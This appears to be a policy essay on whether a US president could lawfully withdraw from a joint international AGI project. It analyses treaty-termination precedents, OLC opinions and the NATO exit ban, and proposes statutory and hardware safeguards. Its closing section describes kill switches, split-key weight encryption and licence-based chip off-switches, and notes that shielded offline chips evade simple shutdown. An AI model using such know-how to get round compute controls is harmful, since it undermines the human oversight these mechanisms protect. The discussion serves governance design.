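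Two of the judges would have dismissed the case for lack of standing. Chief Judge Wright wrote that a president injures members of Congress only by thwarting the will of Congress, and that Congress had not expressed its will on the treaty. It could have passed a law declaring the treaty still in force, but had not tried to. Judge MacKinnon dissented on the merits, arguing that only an Act of Congress could end a treaty. He also accused the majority of trying to keep its ruling from applying to NATO, whose treaty has a similar exit clause.

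The Supreme Court set the appeals court's judgment aside in December and ordered the dismissal of the case, without hearing oral argument. The justices did not agree on a reason. *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* sets out their positions:

| Justices | Position |
|---|---|
| Rehnquist, Burger, Stewart and Stevens | Dismiss, because the dispute was a political question |
| Powell | Dismiss, because Congress had not yet confronted the president; courts could decide such a dispute if it did |
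| Marshall | Dismiss, without giving a reason |
| Brennan | Rule for Carter, because the president alone decides which foreign governments to recognise |
| Blackmun and White | Hear full argument before deciding |

Six justices therefore voted to dismiss, but no single reason had a majority. Only Brennan considered whether Carter had the power to end the treaty, and even he relied on its link to recognising Beijing, a link most treaties would not have. Rehnquist's group observed that different treaties might have to be ended by different procedures.

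*Goldwater* therefore did not establish that presidents may withdraw from treaties on their own authority. The only appellate decision to that effect lost its legal force two weeks after the judges issued it. But Carter won in practice, because the treaty ended on schedule. Presidents have since left dozens of other treaties the same way, and a president who wanted to leave a joint AGI project could cite all of them.

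### Doubts about the precedents

In *Goldwater* the government counted 26 treaty terminations by presidents, 13 of them without Congress. The plaintiffs submitted a list of at least 52 treaties or parts of treaties that had ended with legislative authority. Judge MacKinnon went through the government's 13 examples one by one in his D.C. Circuit dissent, and rejected nearly all of them:

- In five cases, Congress had authorised the exit or passed a law that conflicted with the treaty.
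- In four cases, the other party had already broken or ended the treaty.
- In two cases, the president later withdrew the notice, so the treaty never ended.
- One treaty had lapsed because the Dutch state that signed it no longer existed.
- One had become obsolete. It committed governments to a 1913 system for classifying goods.

McKinley's exit from the Swiss treaty in 1899, for example, followed a tariff law that conflicted with it. One of the 13 examples concerned a lighthouse in Morocco. MacKinnon concluded that presidents had acted alone in only two minor cases since 1788, and he found it almost farcical to base a power over major defence treaties on such examples.

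MacKinnon's classification sometimes gives Congress too much credit. A law that authorises an embargo on Cuba does not obviously authorise the president to end a treaty with Cuba. Even if Japan broke a trade treaty, someone had to decide whether the United States should leave it in response, and Roosevelt did. But MacKinnon was right that the early examples were mostly small and uncontroversial.

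The record is much longer now and includes militarily important agreements, such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with Russia, which Donald Trump announced in 2018 that he would leave. Koh, a Yale law professor who was the State Department's chief lawyer under Barack Obama, has a different objection to these later cases. The Supreme Court sometimes lets long practice settle what the Constitution means, but he argues that Congress must have known about the practice and accepted it. When Koh wrote in 2018, no statute required presidents to tell Congress that they had ended a treaty, and there was no convenient public list of the treaties they had ended. Most exits also concerned agreements that few members of Congress cared about.

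OLC's best answer is that no treaty has ever stayed in force because Congress overruled a president who wanted to leave. This is true, but Congress had never passed a law to keep a president in a treaty. The history is therefore much stronger evidence that a president can leave when Congress is silent than that a president can leave when Congress objects.

### OLC's opinion on NAFTA

OLC wrote its 2018 opinion when Trump was considering leaving NAFTA, which Congress had approved by statute in 1993. The agreement let any member leave on six months' notice. Critics argued that a president who ended it alone would in effect be repealing a statute, and would be using Congress's power to regulate foreign trade.

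OLC answered that NAFTA consisted of two separate legal instruments, an agreement between the president and foreign governments and the American statute that approved it. A president could end the agreement but not the statute, whose future would depend on how Congress had written it. OLC also noted that Congress knew about the exit clause. A 1974 law had required trade agreements to include such a clause to qualify for a faster vote in Congress.

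According to the opinion, the president may use an agreement's exit procedure if Congress approved the agreement without limiting that procedure. OLC cited several earlier exits from agreements that Congress had approved, including Gerald Ford's 1975 notice of withdrawal from the International Labour Organization and Ronald Reagan's 1983 notice of withdrawal from UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency. Trump never used this power to leave NAFTA, which a new agreement replaced in 2020.

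The legal scholar Curtis Bradley argues in *Exiting Congressional-Executive Agreements* (2018) that anyone who accepts a president's power to end Article II treaties has no persuasive reason to deny it for agreements that Congress approved by statute. This would not persuade someone who thinks presidents lack that power over treaties.

The opinion relied on the absence of limits in the statute, so it left open the possibility that Congress could set some. OLC rejected that possibility two years later.

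### The Open Skies dispute

The Treaty on Open Skies, signed in 1992, lets member countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. A country can leave on six months' notice. By 2019 the Trump administration was considering leaving because Russia had restricted some flights and because the administration believed Russia was gaining more intelligence from the treaty than the United States was. Some members of Congress thought leaving would alarm American allies.

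In December 2019 Congress passed a defence law that required the secretaries of state and defence to tell four congressional committees about a withdrawal at least 120 days before giving the other members notice. The secretaries had to state that leaving was in the interest of national security and that they had consulted the other members. The law did not forbid withdrawal or require Congress to approve it.

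On 22 May 2020 the secretaries told Congress that the United States was leaving the Open Skies Treaty, and that the president had ordered them not to wait out the notice period Congress had required. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020), completed four months later, records the legal advice behind that decision. It describes carrying out treaties and conducting diplomacy as exclusive powers of the president. Since leaving a treaty involves both, OLC concluded that Congress could not delay the decision even by 120 days.

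Trump gave notice at once, so the exit took effect on 22 November 2020, while he was still in office. If he had waited 120 days, it would have taken effect in about the middle of March 2021, nearly two months after Joe Biden became president, and Biden could have revoked the notice. The Congressional Research Service's *OLC*, a short analysis of the opinion, notes that some members of Congress objected for this reason. In a joint AGI project, a similar delay could prevent a president who lost an election from withdrawing the country before leaving office.

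OLC relied mainly on *Zivotofsky v. Kerry*, a 2015 Supreme Court case. Congress had passed a law letting citizens born in Jerusalem list Israel as their birthplace on their passports, although the president's policy was not to recognise any country's sovereignty over the city. The Court struck the law down because only the president can recognise foreign governments, and the nation must "speak with one voice" on the subject. OLC applied the same reasoning to leaving treaties.

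An important weakness in the comparison is that the Court based the recognition power partly on the president's express power to receive ambassadors, whereas the Constitution has no similar provision on ending treaties. In a dispute over an AGI agreement, Congress's express powers over money, trade and the armed forces would also count against the president.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the opinion was apparently the first public claim that Congress cannot restrict a president's power to leave treaties. OLC had made the claim before in internal memoranda. In 1979 some senators wanted to require Senate approval for leaving SALT II, a proposed nuclear arms treaty with the Soviet Union. OLC advised that such a requirement would be unconstitutional even if both houses passed it as law. The memorandum is dated 13 November, the day the appeals court heard *Goldwater*, and its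 author, John Harmon, also represented the government in that case. In 1988 OLC again described the power as exclusive when it objected to a bill that would have required the president to end agreements with countries that supported terrorism.

These memoranda show that the idea predates Trump, but they are poor evidence that anyone else accepted it. Neither proposal became law, so no president had to act on the advice. In 2020 Trump became the first president to use the claim to disregard a statute already in force. The public learned of the reasoning only after the exit. Klehm (2020), in *OLC Releases Opinions on the President’s Obligations Related to NAFTA*, reported in late December that OLC had recently published both this opinion and the one on NAFTA.

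### The removal analogy after *Trump v. Slaughter*

The comparison between ending treaties and dismissing officials depends on how much power presidents have over dismissals. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required presidents to get the Senate's consent before dismissing a postmaster. Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor*, it allowed Congress to require a good reason for dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates business competition. Defenders of Congress could therefore reply that even the power to dismiss officials had limits.

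The Court rejected much of that reply on 29 June 2026. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the commission, despite the statute protecting her. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that six justices ruled for Trump and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives all executive power to one person, so officials who exercise it must answer to the president, who can dismiss them at will.

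The law on removing officials helps the president's side. The Constitution does not mention removing officials or leaving treaties, but the Court still found that the president has the power to remove officials. It also held that Congress could not limit that power by statute, and OLC claims the same about the power to leave treaties.

But the case did not concern treaties, and its reasoning does not easily apply to them. The Court wanted presidents to control the people who exercise executive power on their behalf. An allied government does not work for the president, and an agreement with it is a promise by the whole country. Koh argued similarly in 2018 that dismissing officials is largely an internal matter that helps a president ensure they carry out the law, whereas ending a treaty undoes a law.

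The Court's use of history could also weaken the president's case. In *Slaughter*, the majority relied on debates in the First Congress, which it read as confirming that presidents could remove officials alone. In the early history of treaties, Congress cancelled the agreements with France by law in 1798, and decades of shared control over withdrawal followed. On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court upheld job protections for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of its "distinct historical tradition". Lawyers for Congress could argue that leaving treaties has a distinct tradition too.

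The ruling probably makes OLC's analogy somewhat more persuasive to the current justices, but it doesn't settle the matter. It could more immediately affect the Americans who help run a joint AGI project. If Congress created an independent commission to cast US votes in the project, the president could probably fire its members for refusing to vote as instructed.

### Koh's alternative and the *Miller* ruling

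Koh connects his principle that exit should mirror entry to the rule that a later statute can override a treaty. If it takes a new law to displace an old one, a president who cannot repeal a statute alone should not be able to end a treaty of the same legal rank alone.

He draws support from foreign cases, mainly the British case over leaving the European Union. Voters had chosen to leave in a 2016 referendum, and the government planned to give formal notice on its own authority. In *Miller* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that ministers first needed an Act of Parliament, because leaving would remove a source of British law and take away rights that people held under a 1972 statute. The same year, a South African court stopped its government from leaving the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval, and the government revoked its notice.

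*Miller* supports Koh's argument less than it first appears. The British judges accepted that ministers can normally leave treaties without Parliament, but made an exception because leaving the EU would change domestic law. Leaving an agreement does not by itself repeal American statutes, so a president could end the international commitment without changing domestic law. That is closer to the ordinary British case than to *Miller*. The South African court relied on a constitution that expressly gives parliament the power to bind the country to treaties, whereas in the United States the president and the Senate share that power.

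*Miller* also shows that requiring legislative approval may do little to constrain a leader when the legislature agrees with them. Parliament authorised Britain's notice of withdrawal within two months of the ruling. A president whose party controlled Congress might get approval to leave an AGI agreement just as easily, at least if simple majorities had approved the agreement.

Some commentators defend unilateral exit because a president may need to leave an agreement quickly in an emergency, and Congress is slow. They also argue that future presidents may avoid agreements they cannot easily leave. Koh accepts that a genuine emergency could justify an exception, but not a general power to leave unilaterally. He expects the mirror principle to help presidents negotiate, because other governments would trust an agreement more if the next president could not abandon it unilaterally.

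This last argument fits a joint AGI project well. The allies would have to give up training their own large models and share chips they might not get back. They would have good reason to refuse if any future president could end the arrangement by sending a letter. But this is an argument about what the law should be, and no American court has adopted it.

### The president's position under each kind of agreement

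The president would be in the strongest position if the project rested on a sole executive agreement. Even Koh agrees that a president can end a genuine one alone, though which agreements count as genuine could be disputed. Obama made the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran without a vote of approval, but Koh thinks Congress should have taken part in leaving it because Obama was using powers over foreign commerce that Congress had delegated to him. The same argument could apply to an AGI agreement that depended on export controls and public money, but allies who wanted protection from a future president would be unwise to rely on it.

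The president would also be in a strong position to leave an Article II treaty that had an exit clause and that the Senate had approved without conditions. The facts would closely resemble those on which the appeals court ruled for Carter. On this view, requiring 67 votes to enter the agreement would not make it harder to leave.

If the treaty had no exit clause, as in MacAskill's draft, the president's legal argument would be weaker. OLC could no longer claim that the president was only using a right the Senate had consented to. The established practice that scholars recognise covers exits that the treaty or international law allows, and a treaty with no exit clause may not allow one. Presidents have left such treaties before, however.

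With a congressional-executive agreement, the president would have fewer precedents but could rely on OLC's NAFTA opinion and Bradley's argument. The statute would be a bigger obstacle, because any conditions in it, such as requiring allied approval to run the project's computers, could outlast the agreement. Opponents could also argue that the president was destroying something that belonged partly to Congress, which had used its own powers over commerce and spending to create the project.

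The terms of exit could matter as much as the kind of agreement. A clause that allowed withdrawal only in extraordinary circumstances would be a weak restraint, because OLC claimed in 1979 that the president alone could judge whether such circumstances existed. A long notice period would be better. In 2020 the administration ignored the 120 days' notice required by statute but observed the six months required by the treaty, since its theory was that the president was carrying out the treaty's terms. Founders who want a two-year delay should therefore put it in the agreement itself, where a president cannot dismiss it as interference by Congress.

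The president's position would be weakest if Congress had passed a law forbidding exit, as it did for NATO in Section 1250A. The long record of unilateral exits would then be of limited help, because Congress had restricted almost none of them. The president would have to rely on OLC's claim that the power to withdraw belongs exclusively to the president, which no court has accepted.

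## The case that Congress can forbid exit

According to the Congressional Research Service, Section 1250A of the defence authorisation act for 2024 is the only statute that has forbidden a president to leave a treaty. It covers only the North Atlantic Treaty, so it would not keep the United States in an agreement on AGI. But Congress could pass a similar law for a joint AGI project, and Section 1250A is the obvious model.

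### What Section 1250A requires

*What Congress Has Done—and What It Still Needs to Do—to Protect NATO* (Anderson, 2024) traces the law to a proposal Anderson had made several years earlier. Senators from both parties introduced an early version in July 2018 (Clark, 2018, *Senators Introduce Resolution to Limit the President's Authority to Withdraw From NATO*). In December 2019 Congress enacted a narrower measure, which barred the use of federal money to leave the treaty. Trump signed it with a statement asserting the president's exclusive authority in foreign affairs (Taheran, 2023, *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination*).

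Section 1250A came directly from *S.J. Res. 37* (2023). The resolution's main sponsors were Tim Kaine, a Democrat, and Marco Rubio, a Republican who later became secretary of state. Congress added most of the resolution to the annual defence bill, which became law in December 2023.

Under the final text, in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, the president may not "suspend, terminate, denounce, or withdraw" from the treaty without approval. Suspending a treaty pauses a country's obligations, while the other three verbs refer to permanent exit. Countries withdraw from a treaty that continues among the remaining members, and terminate a treaty that has only two. "Denounce" is an older word for exit, and the North Atlantic Treaty's exit clause uses the noun "denunciation."

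Section 1250A gives these words the meaning they have in the Vienna Convention. The Convention does not formally define them, but it treats each as a legal step with its own conditions and consequences. A president who simply ignored the treaty would not obviously have taken any of these steps.

The president can obtain approval from two thirds of the senators present or through an Act of Congress. An Act needs only a majority in each house, although in practice most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate.

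The president must also consult the foreign affairs committees of both houses and, at least 180 days before acting, notify them in writing of "any deliberation or decision" to leave. The treaty requires a further year's notice, so a president who obeyed both rules would need about eighteen months to leave.

Another clause bars the use of federal money to support, "directly or indirectly", any official's decision to leave without approval. A withdrawal letter costs almost nothing to send, so this clause would hardly stop a president from sending one. Its value is mainly legal, because the Constitution forbids spending that Congress has not approved. Opponents could therefore argue that the president had violated Congress's control of public money as well as the ban itself.

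Section 1250A protects only NATO, but it includes a clause against reading this as permission for presidents to withdraw from other treaties on their own. That clause covers only treaties to which the Senate consented, so it would not help a joint AGI project based on an ordinary Act of Congress. Another clause keeps the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one part.

The Senate's version also dealt with lawsuits. Under *S.J. Res. 37*, either house could have passed a resolution authorising its lawyers to sue a president who left without approval, and the resolution would have got a faster vote. Because a house would still have had to vote before its lawyers could sue, this wording was weaker than the advance authorisation that Anderson attributes to the Senate's version. Negotiators from the two houses removed the provision from the final bill, apparently at the House's request.

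### Why a statute weakens the president's position

Courts usually approach disputes between the president and Congress through *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. Justice Robert Jackson agreed in a separate opinion, which became more influential than the main one. He argued that a president's power depends partly on what Congress has done, and he described three situations:

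- **Congress has authorised the action.** The president's power is at its greatest, and courts presume that the action is lawful.
- **Congress has been silent.** The president and Congress may both have power over the subject, or it may be unclear which of them does. Jackson expected the result to depend more on events than on legal theory.
- **Congress has forbidden the action.** The president's power is at its "lowest ebb". The action is lawful only if the Constitution gives the president a power that Congress cannot restrict.

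Section 1250A puts an exit from NATO in the Jackson category where the president's power is weakest, and an equivalent law would do the same for an exit from a joint AGI project. The president could then no longer rely on the long record of exits made while Congress was silent alone, and would have to show that Congress has no power to forbid an exit.

How clearly Congress writes the law also matters. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court described Jackson's categories as points on a spectrum from express permission to express prohibition. If a statute only encouraged the United States to stay in an AGI agreement, or only required consultation before exit, a president could argue that Congress had not forbidden exit.

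### Whether the power to leave is exclusive

In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry*, the case about passports and Jerusalem that OLC relied on in 2020, the Supreme Court upheld a president's refusal to follow a statute. According to the Congressional Research Service, this was apparently the first time it had done so in Jackson's weakest category. The Court held that the president alone can recognise foreign governments, though the Constitution does not expressly mention that power. The Constitution's silence on leaving treaties therefore does not rule out an exclusive power to leave them.

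The Court's treatment of history in *Zivotofsky* also helps the president. Some earlier presidents had consulted Congress about recognition, but the justices regarded this as voluntary cooperation. They gave more weight to the absence of any earlier statute contradicting a president's formal decision on recognition. A president could likewise explain the treaty exits that presidents and Congress made together in the nineteenth century as cooperation, and point out that Congress did not forbid an exit until 2023.

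But the history of treaty exits is less favourable to the president than the history of recognition. In Executive Functions' *Can Trump Defy Congress and Pull Out of the North Atlantic Treaty?*, Jack Goldsmith, a law professor who once led OLC, cites Bradley's research showing that the nineteenth-century executive branch claimed recognition as its exclusive power but made no such claim about ending treaties. Congress also took part in ending treaties more often and more directly.

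The Court in *Zivotofsky* also declined to accept that the president has exclusive power over diplomatic relations in general, and OLC's argument about treaties depends on something close to that power. The justices stressed that Congress could still oppose a president's recognition policy, for example by imposing an embargo or refusing to confirm an ambassador. The Court struck down the passport law because it forced the State Department to contradict the president's position in an official document. A ban on exit would not require the president to tell foreign governments anything.

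*Trump v. United States* (2024), on whether former presidents can be prosecuted, gives the president some further support. The Court again recognised exclusive presidential powers that the Constitution does not expressly mention, including the power to discuss investigations with the Justice Department, but it did not include leaving treaties among them.

*Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) gives Congress some support. Trump had imposed tariffs on imports from most countries under a 1977 law on economic emergencies. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the law did not authorise tariffs. The Constitution gives Congress the power to impose them, and the government conceded that the president has no inherent power to do so in peacetime. The justices therefore did not have to decide whether a president could defy a statute. But the ruling suggests that most of them will not let a president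 take over a power of Congress just because its use affects foreign relations. That would help Congress defend controls on a project's chips and money. It would help less with a ban on sending a withdrawal notice, because the Constitution does not clearly assign the power to send one.

### The argument that exit is a diplomatic act

OLC's best reply is that Congress cannot direct the president's communications with other governments. Only the president negotiates and ratifies treaties, and the president can refuse to ratify one even after the Senate consents. OLC regards a notice of withdrawal as the same kind of act. It accepts that Congress can pass laws to carry out a treaty inside the United States, but denies that this power lets Congress control how the president uses the country's rights under the treaty.

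The argument has practical force because Congress cannot send other governments a letter contradicting the president's notice of withdrawal, and allies need to know whether the United States is still a member.

However, announcing an exit is separate from deciding on one, and Congress has sometimes made the decision itself. The Reagan administration called the 1986 law on the South African air services agreement unconstitutional but complied with it. Goldsmith reasons that a power to order an exit might include a power to forbid one. He also points out that the Necessary and Proper Clause lets Congress pass laws for carrying out the government's other powers, which include making treaties. OLC's Open Skies opinion did not discuss that clause.

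The comparison with ratification is also weaker than it looks. Refusing to ratify a treaty doesn't change the country's obligations, but leaving one ends obligations that the Senate or Congress helped to create, so it is easier to see why Congress should have a say in withdrawal.

Goldsmith, who used to lead OLC, thinks it is "very far from certain" that the Supreme Court would accept OLC's claim. Shortly before Trump's second term, he nevertheless predicted that Trump could probably leave NATO in practice, because executive branch lawyers would approve and courts might never rule. In 2019, he and Bradley had written that a president's authority to leave would be "much less certain" if Congress forbade it (quoted in Taheran).

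Anderson also expects the executive branch to have a harder time than OLC's opinion suggests. He reports that a panel of legal experts he convened in 2019 broadly agreed, and adds that the risk of losing in court might deter a president. Anderson is defending a law based on his own proposal, but his prediction is close to Goldsmith's. Taheran goes further and argues that the Court should hear such a case and rule that the power is not exclusive.

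The Congressional Research Service finds serious arguments on both sides from the Constitution's text, earlier cases and history. It finds no existing ruling that settles the matter, and it does not predict which side would win. Congress seems to have the better argument overall, but a joint AGI project would be relying on a ban on exit that no court has tested.

### Bills to strengthen the NATO ban

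Some members of Congress have tried to fill the gaps in Section 1250A. In March 2025, Jimmy Panetta, a Democrat, and Don Bacon, a Republican, introduced the *NATO Edge Act* (2025) in the House. It would restore the process for authorising lawsuits, but its changes would expire in September 2033.

The bill would also add an exception concerning allies that spend less than 2 percent of their national income on defence and have not promised to reach that level within five years. The wording is unclear about whether this is an additional condition for leaving or a separate permission to leave without Congress. Drafters of an AGI statute could create the same ambiguity if they tried to punish allies for not paying their share of the project.

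Panetta and Joe Wilson, a Republican, introduced a second bill, the NATO Shield Act, on 24 September 2026. According to *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill* (Raufoglu, 2026), the bill would require a president to consult Congress within 72 hours of considering withdrawal and to report on its legal basis, purpose and expected consequences. Any action to withdraw would end after 30 days unless Congress approved it. The bill would also bar spending on an unapproved withdrawal and speed up congressional votes and court review.

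The NATO Shield Act was still a proposal in early October 2026. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

The 30-day limit suits NATO because a country's notice to leave takes effect only after a year, so the limit would expire long before the country left. But someone, normally the president, would still have to tell the allies that the notice no longer stood. In an AGI project, 30 days could also be long enough to copy the model weights and remove them from shared control. A law based on the NATO Shield Act would need to stop such actions from the first day.

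### What a law for a joint AGI project should say

Congress could ban exit in the Act that funded the project. If the project rested on an Article II treaty, the Senate could also make the ban a condition of its consent. The appeals court in *Goldwater* left open whether the Senate may do this. Taheran cites the American Law Institute's *Restatement*, an influential summary of US law, which says such a condition is possible if the president's power to end treaties is not exclusive.

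A president who ratifies a treaty accepts the Senate's conditions on it, so a condition is harder to describe as interference by Congress than a statute is, though OLC rejected a similar idea for the SALT II nuclear arms treaty in 1979. But the Senate cannot control spending or create criminal offences by itself, and a treaty condition would not protect a project founded by executive agreement. The safest course would be to use both a condition and a statute that names the agreement and applies whatever the agreement's legal form.

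Section 1250A forbids a president to suspend the North Atlantic Treaty, but a president could suspend it in practice and call that something else. In an AGI project, the president might announce a "security review" and lock allied staff out of the data centres for several weeks. An AGI statute should therefore forbid any unapproved interruption of the allies' votes, inspections or access, whatever the president calls it.

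A complete ban on interruptions would be unwise, because the project might have to act quickly after discovering a spy. The law could allow a pause of a few days that ended automatically unless Congress extended it. Nobody should be allowed to train, copy or deploy a model during the pause, so that a president would gain little by inventing an emergency.

The law should also specify who decides whether an ally has broken the agreement. Taheran imagines a president who demands that NATO allies spend 25 percent of their national income on defence, calls their refusal a material breach and leaves the alliance. A president could make a similar accusation against the Netherlands over a late delivery of chipmaking equipment. The law could therefore require Congress to confirm a breach before the United States stopped performing its duties.

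Section 1250A does not require the president to keep the promises in the North Atlantic Treaty. The Congressional Research Service points out that even if a court blocked a withdrawal, it might be unable to make the president defend an ally. Likewise, the United States could formally stay in a joint AGI project while the president ignored the other members' votes.

Some lawyers read Section 1250A more broadly. When Trump threatened to take Greenland from Denmark, Just Security's *How Congress Can Preserve NATO and Greenland* (2026) argued that attacking a NATO ally would amount to all four forbidden acts and automatically cut off money for the attack. That reading is hard to reconcile with the law's reliance on the Vienna Convention. An attack would be an extreme breach of the NATO treaty, but the United States would remain a member until some government took a formal step to end its membership.

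It would be more reliable to forbid specific acts that outsiders can observe. Congress has considered such rules for the armed forces. Stars and Stripes (2025) describes a defence bill that would stop the Pentagon from cutting its forces in Europe below 76,000 people or handing over military bases unless it first met a list of requirements. Another proposal, the No Funds for NATO Invasion Act, would bar federal money for invading a NATO member, according to the Office of Rep. Steny Hoyer. A statute for a joint AGI project could forbid anyone to do the following without the votes that the agreement requires:

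- start a large training run or use a new model, even inside the project;
- copy the model weights or move them out of the agreed facilities;
- change the rules on whose instructions the AGI follows;
- remove allied inspectors or disable their monitoring equipment;
- build a separate American system above an agreed size.

These rules would have an important legal advantage over a ban on exit. A court could enforce them even if it accepted OLC's claim about leaving treaties, because training a model in a data centre in Virginia is not a diplomatic act. A president might still argue that the rules interfered with command of the armed forces, especially if the military ran the project. Congress could weaken that argument by putting the project under civilian management.

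The law should state that the rules remain in force if the United States leaves the agreement. After President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, Congress preserved part of the relationship by passing the Taiwan Relations Act, which committed the United States to making defensive weapons available to the island. For an AGI project, Congress would need to pass the law in advance, because a president could misuse the system before a new bill reached a vote.

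Section 1250A restricts spending in support of a decision to leave NATO, but it does not cut off the alliance's ordinary military budget when a president breaks the treaty. An AGI statute could be stricter, because the project would have large continuing costs. Congress could release money in short instalments and stop paying for computing, electricity and staff if the allies' inspectors reported an uncorrected violation.

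Section 1250A applies only to funds that Congress has authorised or appropriated. Under MacAskill's plan, a joint AGI project would sell shares to companies and earn income from its models, so it might not need new public money. A statute forbidding exit from the project should therefore also cover private investment, the project's revenue, and chips or electricity that companies supplied for free. Even then, a financial restriction would be weak if the president acted after training had finished, because running a completed model for a short time would cost much less than building it.

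**Who may sue.** An AGI statute could authorise the lawyers of both houses to sue as soon as a violation occurred, without another vote. Otherwise, a majority loyal to the president could keep its house out of court. A statutory authorisation would also avoid the need for renewal every two years, when the House adopts its internal rules afresh. Anderson believes that the Senate could adopt a longer-lasting authorisation by itself.

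Congress could also allow lawsuits by people and organisations with something specific to lose, such as companies that had invested in the project, suppliers that had lent it equipment, and allied governments that owned shares in it. This would not guarantee them standing, but the case would not depend entirely on members of Congress. The law could also require courts to hear the case within days and let a judge immediately halt copying or deployment until the case ended.

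### What a later Congress could undo

No Congress can prevent a later Congress from repealing its laws. A president who wanted to leave a joint AGI project would sign a repeal, and its supporters in Congress could attach it to a large defence or spending bill that other members were reluctant to oppose. Section 1250A itself passed as part of a defence bill.

A later Congress could also approve withdrawal through the ban's own procedure. According to Congress.wiki (2025), Senator Mike Lee's bill of June 2025 would order the president to give notice within 30 days that the US is leaving NATO, and declares that it satisfies the requirement for congressional approval. It would also end American contributions to NATO's common budgets. Congress Docket's *NATO Act* (2025) lists a House bill with a similar purpose, which went to the Foreign Affairs Committee in December 2025.

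Requiring two thirds of the Senate to approve any exit would not solve the problem, because a later Act could remove that requirement by ordinary majorities. Congress could also give presidents permission to leave whenever they choose, as it did with the Oregon treaty in 1846. A later president could use that permission after the members who voted for it had left Congress.

Under US law, the ban on exit would last as long as either house of Congress refused to repeal it or approve an exit. If Congress did repeal it, a long notice period in the agreement would still bind the United States under international law.

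## The case for making exit costly: shared hardware, split keys and treaty-following AI

A law against leaving restrains a president only while courts enforce it and Congress keeps it. Another approach tries to limit what the United States could take with it if a president left anyway. Under MacAskill's plan for Forethought, half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, the leaders of every founding member could use kill switches, and the model weights would stay encrypted unless six of the nine founders agreed to unlock them. He intends the kill switches and the encryption to protect the allies if the United States takes over the data centres after creating AGI.

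### When leaving pays

Leaving pays when the value a country could keep outside the project, minus the cost of leaving, is greater than the value of staying:

*value kept outside − cost of leaving > value of staying*

Suppose, for illustration, that the whole project is worth 100 and the US share is worth 52. If the United States could keep only half of the project's value on leaving, it would have 50, so it would be worse off leaving even with no other losses. If it could keep nine tenths, it would have 90, and it would be better off leaving unless its other losses came to at least 38.

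The allies can therefore discourage the United States from leaving in two ways. They can divide the computers or lock the weights, so that it would keep less if it left, and they can make leaving more damaging by cutting off its chip supply.

However, the president's interests may differ from the country's. A president who wants to rule without checks might value sole control of AGI at twice what it is worth to the country. That president would value half of the project at 100 and would gain by leaving unless leaving cost at least 48. If leaving cost nothing, the allies could deter this president only by ensuring that the United States kept no more than 26. Measures that would keep an ordinary government in the project could therefore fail against the kind of leader the allies fear most.

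An imperfect lock can deter exit if the president doesn't know in advance whether engineers can break it. If the president saw only a 60 percent chance of getting a seized system to work, keeping nine tenths of a total value of 100 would be worth 54 on average, and even a further loss of 2 would make leaving not worthwhile.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, add the danger of an AI race to this kind of calculation. They imagine two rival blocs that have agreed to restrain AI development. Staying in the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Leaving does not pay if

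*U* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1

where *U* is the value of winning the race, *d* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *p* is the chance that the first bloc to leave wins. With *U* at 1.5 and *d* at 10 percent, leaving pays only if *p* is above about 74 percent. Aarne and Petrie think that quick detection could keep it lower, because the other bloc would start racing too.

The allies in a joint AGI project might not be able to race, so a president who left with a nearly finished system might think the United States was almost certain to win. With *p* at 100 percent and *U* still at 1.5, leaving would be a bad bet only if the chance of catastrophe were above one in three.

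### Dividing the data centres

A president could send soldiers into a data centre in Virginia, but taking one in Japan or the Netherlands would mean attacking an ally. If the United States left the project, it would lose access to the half of the project's computers that were abroad.

Half the chips may still provide much more than half of the value. A finished model can run on fewer chips, although fewer copies can work at once. The United States also has most of the world's AI computing power, and a president could order American companies to make some of it available. Dividing the data centres would be most effective during training, if the training run needed every site.

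It is unclear whether a training run could work that way. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, using ordinary internet connections. It is uncertain whether such methods can keep up with the most advanced models. If they can, they would also help a president who had withdrawn from the project, because engineers could replace the foreign chips by combining chips from many American sites.

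The allies could instead keep working copies of the model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an American-led project with a jointly acquired computing cluster. If security were good enough, the project could send the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each participating country. A president who left the project would still have the AGI, but so would the allies. This might remove much of the benefit of leaving for a president who wants to dominate other countries.

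However, every copy of the model is another target for thieves. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that someone who obtained a model's weights could remove its safeguards and distribute the altered model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) favours keeping weights at a small number of sites, and cautions that protecting them from the most capable governments could take many years. Nine national copies would also give nine leaders a chance to misuse the system. The founders would have to decide whether they feared an American monopoly more than theft or misuse by another member.

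### Kill switches

The simplest kill switch is a command that tells a data centre to shut down, but whoever controls the building can disconnect it from the network. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips that are shielded and offline. In his design, chips stop working unless they keep receiving permission:

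1. Each chip contains thousands of small security circuits. When the chip starts up, each circuit has a usage allowance of zero.
2. The circuit generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorises the chip's use.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can use an old licence again.
4. The circuit checks the signature and increases its allowance. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and at zero the circuit blocks an essential part of the chip's work.

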